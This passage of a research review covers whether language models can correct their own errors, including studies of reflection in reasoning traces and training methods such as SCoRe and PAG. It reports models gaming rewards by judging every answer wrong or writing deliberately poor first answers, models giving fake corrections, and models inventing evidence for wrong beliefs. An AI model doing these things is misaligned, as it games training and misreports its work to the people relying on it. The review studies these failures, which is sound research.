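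A more basic problem is that the proof treats an external error as fixed text and an internal error as a disturbance that arises during generation. Self-Correction Bench inserts both errors as fixed text, so this difference cannot explain the gap.

The theory also fails to explain the effect of "Wait". It gives each correction marker a sensitivity κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the hidden state, and requires κ to exceed a threshold of (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). The derivation first yields the opposite inequality, with κ below the threshold, and then reverses it without a valid step. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate κ at 0.243 for "Wait" and compare it with a threshold of 0.026, which assumes ρ = 0.95. But by their theorem, a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot. The two affected text models had ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31, which make the threshold negative, so every marker would exceed it.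 The theory is therefore a conjecture about error growth with little support so far.

### Errors the models made themselves

An inserted error may be easier to notice because it may be one the model would never make. Tsui therefore collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made on maths and factual questions, and put them in the user's message. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions. A blind-spot rate can't be calculated here, because the test included only errors that the models had left uncorrected in their own answers.

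Qwen2.5-7B solved 89.5% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was inserted in the user's message, but it corrected only 6.4% of its own errors on a separate, harder set of maths problems. Without the two most difficult groups in that set, it corrected 12.5% of 64 errors. Tsui treats the corrected share as a minimum for the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, though a new attempt can also succeed by luck. The uncorrected errors could reflect missing knowledge or a failure to detect the error. Tsui warns that the 64.5% rate does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

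A model's own errors are hard for it to correct partly because they occur on problems it has already failed once. Li found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and suggests that the errors a stronger model still makes are harder to repair.

The same contrast appears before fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested 40 partly trained versions of the OLMo-2 models on six datasets, adding "Wait" after a wrong solution. The models recovered from at least one inserted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of version and dataset, but from at least one of their own in only 154. Requiring only one success is a lenient test, and every version of the same size had failed the own-error questions. Still, the result shows that some ability to correct errors exists before any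 training on conversations or rewards.

Where text appears in a conversation can also matter more when the model wrote it than when it was inserted. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate software patches and measured the chance that a working patch scored higher than a failing one. For GPT-5's own patches, this was 0.99 when the patch appeared in a new user message, 0.92 when GPT-5 had written it in the previous turn and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Claude Sonnet 4, rating GPT-5's patches as if they were its own, stayed at 0.99. GPT-5 could recognise most of its failures, but less reliably just after producing them. Tests with inserted errors may therefore underestimate this effect, even though they make models' mistakes look easier to repair than they are.

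### Triggering an ability or building one

If a model can already correct its errors but seldom does, training may only have to trigger that ability. A few thousand examples could be enough, as in the fine-tuning experiment on Llama, and a right-or-wrong reward would have some successful corrections to reinforce. If the model cannot detect its errors, a trigger makes it reconsider right and wrong answers alike, so training has to teach it to detect them.

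Some abilities fall between these cases. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction in the activations of a base model (a model before fine-tuning) that is related to backtracking, or abandoning a line of reasoning and going back. Shifting activations along this direction made the model fine-tuned for reasoning backtrack, but it did not have this effect on the base model. The base model already represented something useful for backtracking, and fine-tuning taught the model to use it.

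Training a model on inserted errors may not teach it to detect its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. One fifth of the worked solutions contained inserted mistakes, each followed by an admission and the correct step. They then tested the models on new inserted errors and on errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

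Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of the inserted Sudoku errors but only 8% of the errors from its sister version. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of the inserted errors and 20% of its sister version's. The inserted errors were fairly realistic, since a large sample of them included at least 95% of the multiplication errors that the sister versions had made. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of its sister version's errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of the failures it repeated the original mistake.

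Wu and colleagues conclude that the errors used in training have to match those the model makes in context, and that a list of plausible mistakes does not match them. Reinforcement learning can supply matching errors by sampling first attempts from the model as it trains, so the model has to correct its own errors.

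## How often reasoning models change an answer when they reflect on it

Reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before their final answer. Many developers train them with reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The traces contain many remarks such as "Wait, let me check that", which look like intrinsic self-correction. Researchers who compared the answers before and after these reflections found that the reflections rarely changed the answer.

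### Why reinforcement learning seemed to have solved the problem

The best-known evidence of self-correction came from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which began to check its work as its accuracy rose, although DeepSeek-AI had given it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes the humanlike tone of these reflections, one of which contained the phrase "aha moment". Longer reasoning traces also tended to go with higher accuracy in other models. These observations suggested, but did not establish, that a right-or-wrong reward had taught the model to find and fix its own errors.

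*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, on 500 competition maths questions. The base model wrote reflective phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" even before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 also had examples to imitate, because DeepSeek-AI started its training with thousands of conversational reasoning traces, according to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

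### Finding the answers inside a trace

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tracked the answers within each reasoning trace, because counting phrases cannot show whether a reflection changed the answer. They split each trace into lines and had a language model mark every line that gave an answer to the question, which they call a candidate answer. This requires identifying what the question asks for, but not solving the problem. A program then checked each candidate against the answer key. The reasoning model never received the results, so this is still intrinsic self-correction, though it happens within one response rather than in a separate correction turn.

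Everything after the first candidate answer counts as reflection, and each stretch between two successive candidates counts as one reflection. If the right answer is 24 and the candidates are 18, 18, 24 and 24, the first reflection repeats a wrong answer, the second corrects it and the third keeps the right one. Kang and colleagues call a reflection confirmatory if it repeats the previous answer, whether right or wrong, and corrective if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. A reflection can also replace one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one.

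People checked 426 candidate answers extracted from 100 reasoning traces and accepted 94% of them. Changing the marking model or prompt hardly affected where the first candidate appeared.

The study covered eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Some were trained by reinforcement learning and others by imitating the traces of stronger models. Each model produced 3,427 traces on five sets of maths problems. The AIME sets from 2024 and 2025 supplied 1,920 of these traces, because each of their 60 problems was run 32 times.

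### How many errors reflection corrects

More than 90% of the reflections kept the model's earlier answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens across models and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure doesn't tell us how often reflection fixes a wrong answer, because it also counts reflections on answers that were already right. Most first candidates were right, and a model that confirms a right answer five times adds five reflections to the total. Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a better idea of the fix rate. They trained a small model to spot candidate answers while Qwen3-8B was writing, and ended the reasoning at the first one. The last column below shows the accuracy lost divided by the share of answers that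 were wrong at that point.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy when stopped at the first candidate (%) | Accuracy with full reasoning (%) | Net share of errors corrected by continuing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 54 |
| AMC | 90.0 | 93.0 | 30 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 19 |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0 | 70.8 | 17 |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9 | 80.2 | 14 |

These shares are probably somewhat too high, because the small model sometimes mistakes another line for an answer and stops the reasoning too early. Still, reflection seems to correct a modest share of the errors on hard problems and perhaps half on easy ones. This takes a lot of computation, since stopping at the first candidate answer saved 29.9% of the tokens.

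### What models learn from traces with more reflection

Training on reflective traces improves models, even though the reflections rarely change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended correctly and gave the right answer more than six times. They cut a copy of each trace at each of its first six candidate answers, added a marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model that produced the trace write the final answer. This produced six training sets with different amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one cut at the first candidate covered 6,754 questions, while the one cut at the sixth, whose traces were longer, covered 3,405.

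Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the sets made from Qwen3-8B's traces. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on traces cut at the first. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 points of the difference and later reflections for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per answer. They suggest that reflections often show other ways to solve the same problem, which helps a model solve new problems on its first try, but they did not test this explanation separately.

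However, this experiment could hardly have taught models to correct wrong answers. According to Kang and colleagues, the traces gave the correct answer wherever they were cut, so the first candidate must already have been right. The longer versions mostly added confirmations of it.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues tested whether models learn to correct themselves by imitating corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, they had one trace in which Qwen3-8B corrected a wrong candidate and one in which every candidate was right. They built five training sets in which the share of problems with a corrective trace ranged from 0% to 100%. This share had no clear effect on how often the trained models corrected their own wrong candidates. For Llama, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one was 5.0% with no corrective traces and 5.3% with only corrective ones.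 For Qwen, it was 4.1% and 3.6%. Accuracy showed no trend either.

This is stronger evidence that imitating corrections does not teach a model to correct itself, but the errors in the traces were Qwen3-8B's, and the models that imitated the traces make different ones. Wu and colleagues' experiments with inserted errors also point to this limit.

Reinforcement learning avoids that mismatch, but again it mostly improved the first candidate answer. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the first candidate rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Because fewer errors were left to correct after training, reflection corrected a slightly larger share of them. The reward depended only on the final answer,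 which a model can improve by getting the first candidate right. Training for a separate second attempt can reward the correction itself.

### Later solutions and prompted reflection

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) conclude more harshly in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors") that later solutions in a trace do more harm than good. They compared the first complete solution with later ones from five models on AIME 2025 and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They report that later solutions fail to correct a wrong first one in 75.4% to 82.8% of cases. But the denominator excludes only cases where both solutions were right, so it also includes cases where a right first solution was followed by a wrong one. Later solutions corrected between 1.1% and 8.2% of wrong first solutions.

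Changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right in every combination of model and test, by a factor of 1.8 to 24. This conflicts with the small gains Kang and colleagues measured on some of the same models and problems, possibly because a wrong later solution does not always become the final answer. Kang and colleagues compared the first candidate with the final answer, and their early-stopping test confirmed that accuracy falls when the later reasoning is removed. Their result is therefore the better guide to how reflection affects accuracy.

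Jiang and colleagues also tested how Qwen3-8B responds when told it has made an error, by inserting prompts that signalled an early mistake into its traces. During its first solution, the model corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In another 32.4%, it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the mistake. In later solutions, these fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving about 5% for real corrections. An error is apparently much harder to undo once a model has built a full solution on it, even with external feedback.

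Some reflections may fail because they are too shallow. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted the steps of reasoning traces into 17 categories, including four kinds of reflection. DeepSeek-R1's traces often contained checks but rarely any analysis of what had caused an error or how to change the approach. Its checks after a first answer corrected only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors. QwQ, an open reasoning model from the Qwen developers, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

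Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut each trace after the first wrong answer and prompted the model, with instructions and examples, to look for the cause of the error, consider what it could have done differently and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69.3%). The models could therefore solve many of these problems, but the experiment does not show that they could find their errors unaided. They chose the cases using the answer key, so they could not measure how often the prompt would make a right answer wrong. They also did not compare the prompt with a plain second try or with adding "Wait", which had helped other models a lot in Tsui's experiments.

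*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why finding the cause of an error could matter. In the theory, a solution is a path of *n* steps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, a whole attempt succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, which is only about 1% for *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 20. After a failed attempt, reflection marks one step as wrong and makes the model less likely to take it again. Marking the first wrong step rules out every path that continues from it. If reflection marks that step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with *n*.

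If reflection detects errors only in the second half of the path, the model can try many continuations without reconsidering its early steps. In the worst case that Wolf and colleagues analyse, its chance of choosing a right first step stays the same for 2^(*n*/2) attempts, or 1,024 for *n* = 20. The theory assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has marked as wrong. Real models do, and Wolf and colleagues found that the resulting loops caused many unsuccessful traces.

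In more open-ended tasks, training for long reasoning does not seem to help models correct a failure they have been told about. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write new trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer and one right answer. When automatic judges found a question invalid, the model analysed what had gone wrong and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but in 97 of 120 classified failures the new question had the same kind of fault as the old one. Models marketed for reasoning gained no more than the others. The judges agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact shares are uncertain.

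### Corrections before the first candidate

Kang and colleagues' method misses any correction that a model makes before it writes a candidate answer. If a model notices a wrong multiplication halfway through and fixes it, the answer counts as correct on the first try. The improvement in first candidates after training may therefore be partly due to better correction along the way. However, the fine-tuned models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first candidate whichever training set they had learned from, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind.

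Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested early correction directly. Seven open models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of" to "60% more than". The original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it. The table shows five of the models.

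| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K, no inserted error | GSM8K, inserted error | MATH-500, no inserted error | MATH-500, inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost completely from inserted errors, but in the study by Chen and colleagues its later checks corrected almost nothing. Both results can hold if the model catches most of its mistakes before it reaches an answer and cannot detect the ones that remain. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that inserted errors are also easier to notice than a model's own. QwQ's recovery depended on style too, falling from 66.4% to 24.0% on GSM8K when a different model had written the opening.

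d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy anywhere in a trace, whether or not a candidate had appeared. They used GPT-4o to label more than a million traces, mostly from small Qwen2.5 and Llama models during reinforcement learning, and found such a change in 6.3% of them. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%. That gap is misleading, because more than four fifths of the traces with a change came from a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved. On maths alone the figures were 14.4% and 32.7%, and comparing traces on the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points. A model may change its strategy because it is already in trouble, so even this gap doesn't show that the change did harm.

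The study provides less evidence about strong reasoning models. It includes DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500, but the model was only about 54% accurate on traces without a change of strategy, whereas Silver and colleagues measured 91.9% overall. Something in the set-up probably lowered its accuracy.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also ran every maths problem a second time with a sentence asking the small model to reconsider. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. By their counts, the model fixed 23% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy therefore rose because the model had started with more wrong answers than right ones, and there is no sign that it could tell them apart.

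Their detector still relies on wording, and they warn that it misses changes of mind the model doesn't state. Wolf and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on wording. They cut a trace about every 1,000 tokens, let the model continue repeatedly from each cut, and recorded the share of continuations that reached the right answer. A real correction should raise that share even if no candidate answer has appeared yet. In successful traces by a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, most self-corrections changed the share very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. This agrees with the findings based on candidate answers, though only for a very small model.

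A model may also lean towards an answer before it writes any reasoning. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked two Qwen3 models for an immediate answer and, separately, for an answer after full reasoning. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the same wrong answer in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the model and test. In the other cases, reasoning led to a different answer, which was sometimes right. A count of reflections after the first candidate answer would miss most of those changes. The repeated errors don't prove that the model reasoned towards its first guess, since a misleading question can produce the same mistake twice.

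Shen and Yao also found cases where Qwen3-8B had changed its answer during reasoning, and asked it to choose between the two answers without saying which came first. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it picked that answer in 6.7% of cases on one test and never on the other.

### Models released in 2026

Few comparable counts exist of how often the newest models change an answer, partly because many of their developers do not publish the full traces. Counting reflective words is a poor substitute, because the counts cannot be compared between models and do not show whether an answer changed. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), which tests models that read images, needed a different list of markers for almost every model. It counted words such as "wait" and "rechecking" for GPT-5.4, bold headings about revision for Gemini 3 Flash,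 and phrases such as "need verify" for Kimi K3.

The closest evidence comes from *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on 125 kinds of spatial puzzle that they solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. Open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, rarely corrected wrong beliefs they formed early in their reasoning, and instead invented evidence for them. Many of the errors were misread screenshots, which more reasoning may not fix, so corrections could be more common in mathematics. The strongest closed model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1% of the puzzles, compared with 32.0% for Kimi K3, but this doesn't show whether it corrects itself more often.

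A separate review after the answer can still help recent models. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) tested four of them, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 170 maths problems each. Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine method raised their average accuracy from 42.2% to 50.3%. The result depended heavily on the review method. DeepSeek V4-Pro's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2% with Self-Refine but fell to 37.6% with another procedure.

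## Training on correction turns that carry no feedback

Kang and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer mostly improves a model's first answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) instead trained Google's Gemini models on a separate correction turn. In their method, SCoRe, the model answers a problem and then receives a fixed request that begins "There might be an error in the solution above" and asks it to correct any error. The request is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. An answer checker grades both attempts, but the grades are used only for the reward, so the correction turn carries no feedback in training or in use.

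### Why imitating corrections fell short

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset twice each. In one method, STaR, they kept only the cases where the second attempt corrected a wrong first answer. In another, Pair-SFT, they paired a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem, as if the model had corrected itself. They also tried a version of each method with extra examples in which a right answer stayed right.

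The table gives results on 500 test problems. The fix and break rates follow from the published shares of problems that changed.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH (%) | First attempt | Second attempt | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 | 35.4 |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
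| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

The base model changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones. Training with STaR made this worse, probably because every training example contained an error to fix. Adding examples in which the first and second answers were both right prevented most of these changes, but it also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With Pair-SFT, adding them eliminated both the harmful changes and the corrections.

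Kumar and colleagues attribute these results to two failures. One is distribution shift, a mismatch between the errors in the training examples and the errors the trained model makes. Over the course of training, the Pair-SFT model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but worse at correcting its own new first attempts. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with inserted errors. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the model had originally made the errors itself, but they became a poor match as training changed it.

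The other failure is behaviour collapse, where the model learns to give the best first answer it can and then repeats it with little or no change. The fine-tuned models often made no edits between the two attempts, whereas the base model sometimes rewrote much of its solution.

### How reinforcement learning also collapses

Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts removes the mismatch in errors but does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow. The model soon learned to keep its first answer in most cases.

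The same weights produce both attempts, so the reward can rise in two ways. The model can learn to improve its first answer, or it can learn to solve the training problems on the first attempt and repeat the answer on the second. When the first answer is already right, repeating it gets the full reward and changing it can only lower the reward. Both strategies can do equally well on the training problems, but repeating the answer doesn't help on a new problem that the model gets wrong at first.

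Training a model only on single answers can also make it less likely to revise. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on single answers, and found that the trained models tended to repeat earlier answers when asked to try again. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the share of distinct answers across turns fell from 38.0% to 15.4%.

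### The two stages of SCoRe

SCoRe first trains the model to write a better second attempt while keeping its first attempts as they were. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. Let *D*₁ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model's first attempts and the base model's. This measures how far two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when they are identical. On MATH, the first stage maximises the average of

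*r*₂ − 0.1 × *D*₁.

The penalty on *D*₁ discourages the model from raising the reward by solving the problem at the first attempt. The model therefore keeps making its usual errors and has to learn how to respond to them. A much weaker penalty, left out of the formula, limits changes to the model's responses in general.

The second stage starts from the resulting model and rewards both attempts. It also adds a bonus to the second attempt of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), with α = 10, so that the objective becomes the average of

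*r*₁ + *r*₂ + 10(*r*₂ − *r*₁) − 0.01 × (*D*₁ + *D*₂),

where *D*₂ is the same divergence for second attempts. The bonus gives these rewards:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Bonus | Reward for the second, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 11, while two right answers earn only 2. If the first attempt were trained on that total, the model would get the most reward by answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. SCoRe avoids this incentive by training each attempt only on its own reward, so a wrong first attempt earns nothing even if the second is right.

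The bonus works on average like an elevenfold weight on second attempts, although it looks like a special penalty for spoiling a right answer. The second attempt's reward equals 11*r*₂ − 10*r*₁, and *r*₁ is already fixed when the model starts to revise. A right revision therefore gets a reward 11 higher than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was right (1 against −10) or wrong (11 against 0). The −10*r*₁ term doesn't depend on the revision, so it has no effect on the average update to the revision. The added weight makes second attempts matter more relative to first attempts and to the penalty for drifting from the base model.

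In some runs, Kumar and colleagues also had the model revise first attempts sampled from the base model. This gave it errors to correct even after its own first attempts had improved, and they found it especially useful when training data were limited.

### What SCoRe gained

The best-known figures for SCoRe are gains of 15.6 percentage points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each figure is SCoRe's change from the first attempt to the second minus the base model's change. On MATH, SCoRe gained 4.4 points and the base model lost 11.2, a difference of 15.6 points. On HumanEval, SCoRe gained 12.2 points and the base model gained 3.0; the difference is given as 9.1 rather than 9.2 because of rounding.

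| Accuracy (%) | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, base model | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| HumanEval, base model | 53.7 | 56.7 | +3.0 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| HumanEval, SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | +12.2 | 32.1 | 5.8 |

On MATH, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. It corrected 29 wrong answers, up from 23 for the base model, and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones, down from 79. That second change accounts for 14.4 points of the 15.6-point gain. The higher fix rate is still evidence of learning, since the errors that remained after training were probably harder. But the gain would have been much smaller if the base model had been given a less harmful prompt. Self-Refine prompting cut the base model's drop in accuracy to 1.0 point without any training.

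The HumanEval result is better evidence that a model can learn to repair its errors. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on a different set of programming problems, MBPP. Its fix rate on HumanEval nearly doubled, and the additional fixes account for about four fifths of the 9.1-point improvement. Skill at repairing another model's errors was again a poor predictor of self-correction. Pair-SFT did almost as well as SCoRe at repairing another model's faulty programs (59.8% against 60.6%), but its own accuracy on HumanEval fell by 1.8 points between attempts.

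Further runs on MATH left out one part of the method at a time.

| Training | First attempt (%) | Second attempt (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| No first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of reinforcement learning in the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |

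Both the first stage and the bonus seem to help, but removing either one changed the gain between attempts by only 9 to 11 problems out of 500. Training on single answers gave the best first attempts. SCoRe's second attempts beat them by 2.6 points, or 13 problems, although SCoRe needs two responses to do this. This comparison is more useful than the gain between attempts for someone deciding how to train a model.

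Kumar and colleagues also compared ways of using a fixed number of responses. With 32 responses per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Using half of the responses to revise the other half, and then voting, raised it by 10.5 points. When the model, which had been trained on only one round of revision, made up to ten attempts in a row, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

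### SCoRe in other hands

Later researchers tested SCoRe on other models and found smaller gains. *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025) applied it to a model that reads images as well as text. Accuracy rose between attempts on seven of eight benchmarks, with an average gain of 2.5 points across all eight. The model rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one, but its first attempts were less accurate than those of a model trained with GRPO.

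Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reimplemented SCoRe because Google had not published the code. They compared it with reinforcement learning on single answers, plain reinforcement learning on two attempts, and their own method, PAG (Policy as Generative Verifier). Each cell in the table below gives accuracy on the first attempt and after correction.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, average of four maths tests |
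|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.2 → 52.4 | 28.7 → 26.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Single answers | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Plain two attempts | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

The plain method gained about two points between attempts on the two smaller tests, even though the model increasingly repeated its answers during training. With SCoRe, the model changed its answers more often, but its final score was no higher than the plain method's on either test and only half a point higher on the 7-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from Google's and set the bonus to α = 1 after finding that 5 and 10 did no better, so their results may understate how well Google's version could perform. Still, the results make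 it doubtful that the two stages are generally necessary.

### Revising only after the model's own check

PAG adds a check between the attempts. The model goes through its solution step by step, then judges whether the answer is right. If it judges the answer wrong, it writes a new solution; otherwise it stops. In training, the rewards are based on an answer key. The model gets 1 for each correct solution, 1 for each correct judgement, and a bonus for improvement between solutions. In use, it has no answer key and relies only on its own judgement.

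This arrangement discourages collapse because the model no longer has to write a second attempt after an answer it has labeled correct. When Jiang and colleagues made the model revise every answer, it soon went back to repeating its answers. PAG reached the highest final accuracy in all three columns of the table, but part of its lead came from better first attempts. On Llama-3-8B, it gained 1.6 points from the first attempt to the second, half of SCoRe's 3.2.

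When checking its own answers after training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model recognised 91.2% of the right ones, up from 52.9%, and 65.8% of the wrong ones, up from 4.4%. Some of this improvement probably came from learning to state a readable judgement. If the untrained model had always stated one, it would have accepted about 96% of its wrong answers but only about 53% of its right ones, which is hard to believe.

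These figures also limit the fix and break rates. PAG revises an answer only after rejecting it, and the trained model accepted at least 91.2% of its right answers, so the break rate is at most 8.8%, and breaks make up at most 5.5% of all problems. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points, so fixes must make up between 3.0% and 8.5% of all problems, which puts the fix rate between 8% and 22%. The model caught 65.8% of its errors but repaired at most about a third of the ones it caught, so repair was a bigger obstacle than detection after training.

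Rewards have to be assigned to the right turn. When Jiang and colleagues let later rewards count towards earlier turns, the model learned to judge every answer wrong when checking its work, because that gave it another chance to earn a reward. When they rewarded only the last output, it judged every answer right. In a third version, they gave no reward for the first solution, so the model could gain by writing arbitrary first answers, which were easy to judge wrong and easy to improve on. SCoRe also avoids this danger by giving each attempt its own reward.

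*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOC, which trains a model to go through a similar cycle of solving, checking and revising in a single response. SPOC first fine-tunes the model on constructed examples of the cycle, then rewards correct solutions and correct checks. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 52.2% to 61.0%. The trained model's first solutions were already 59.0% accurate, so revision contributed 2 of the 8.8 points. The model corrected 18 of its 205 wrong first answers (9%) and changed 8 of its 295 right ones to wrong ones (3%).

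Revision added even less to larger models. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.4% after revision, and Llama-3.3-70B's stayed at 77.8%. Zhao and colleagues explain that stronger models tend to solve the problem on the first attempt, which the reward encourages. But each model still had more than 110 wrong answers to correct, and when checking them, the two models marked 87% and 78% as correct, respectively, compared with only 34% for the 8-billion-parameter model. A large model trained this way can therefore have high accuracy but fail to correct itself because it marks most of its wrong answers as correct.

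### Learning when to refine from pairs of responses

In *ReVISE*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) replaced the written check with a single choice. After each answer, the model produces a marker that either ends the response or signals a revision. They trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one without reinforcement learning.

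ReVISE first trains the model only to choose whether to revise, teaching it to prefer ending after its right answers and announcing a revision after its wrong ones. The model then learns what to write after the announcement, with the reference solution as the preferred continuation of a wrong answer. The model generates the wrong answers but not the corrections, so ReVISE relies more on outside material than SCoRe does. None of this material is in the context when the model corrects itself.

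On GSM8K, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 28.1% when it learned to detect errors before learning to correct them, and 22.6% when it learned both at once. Learning in sequence also made it better at judging its own answers. The chance that it was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was 76%, compared with 71% when it learned both at once. The correction step slightly reduced this ability, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the model forgetting some of what it had learned in the first step.

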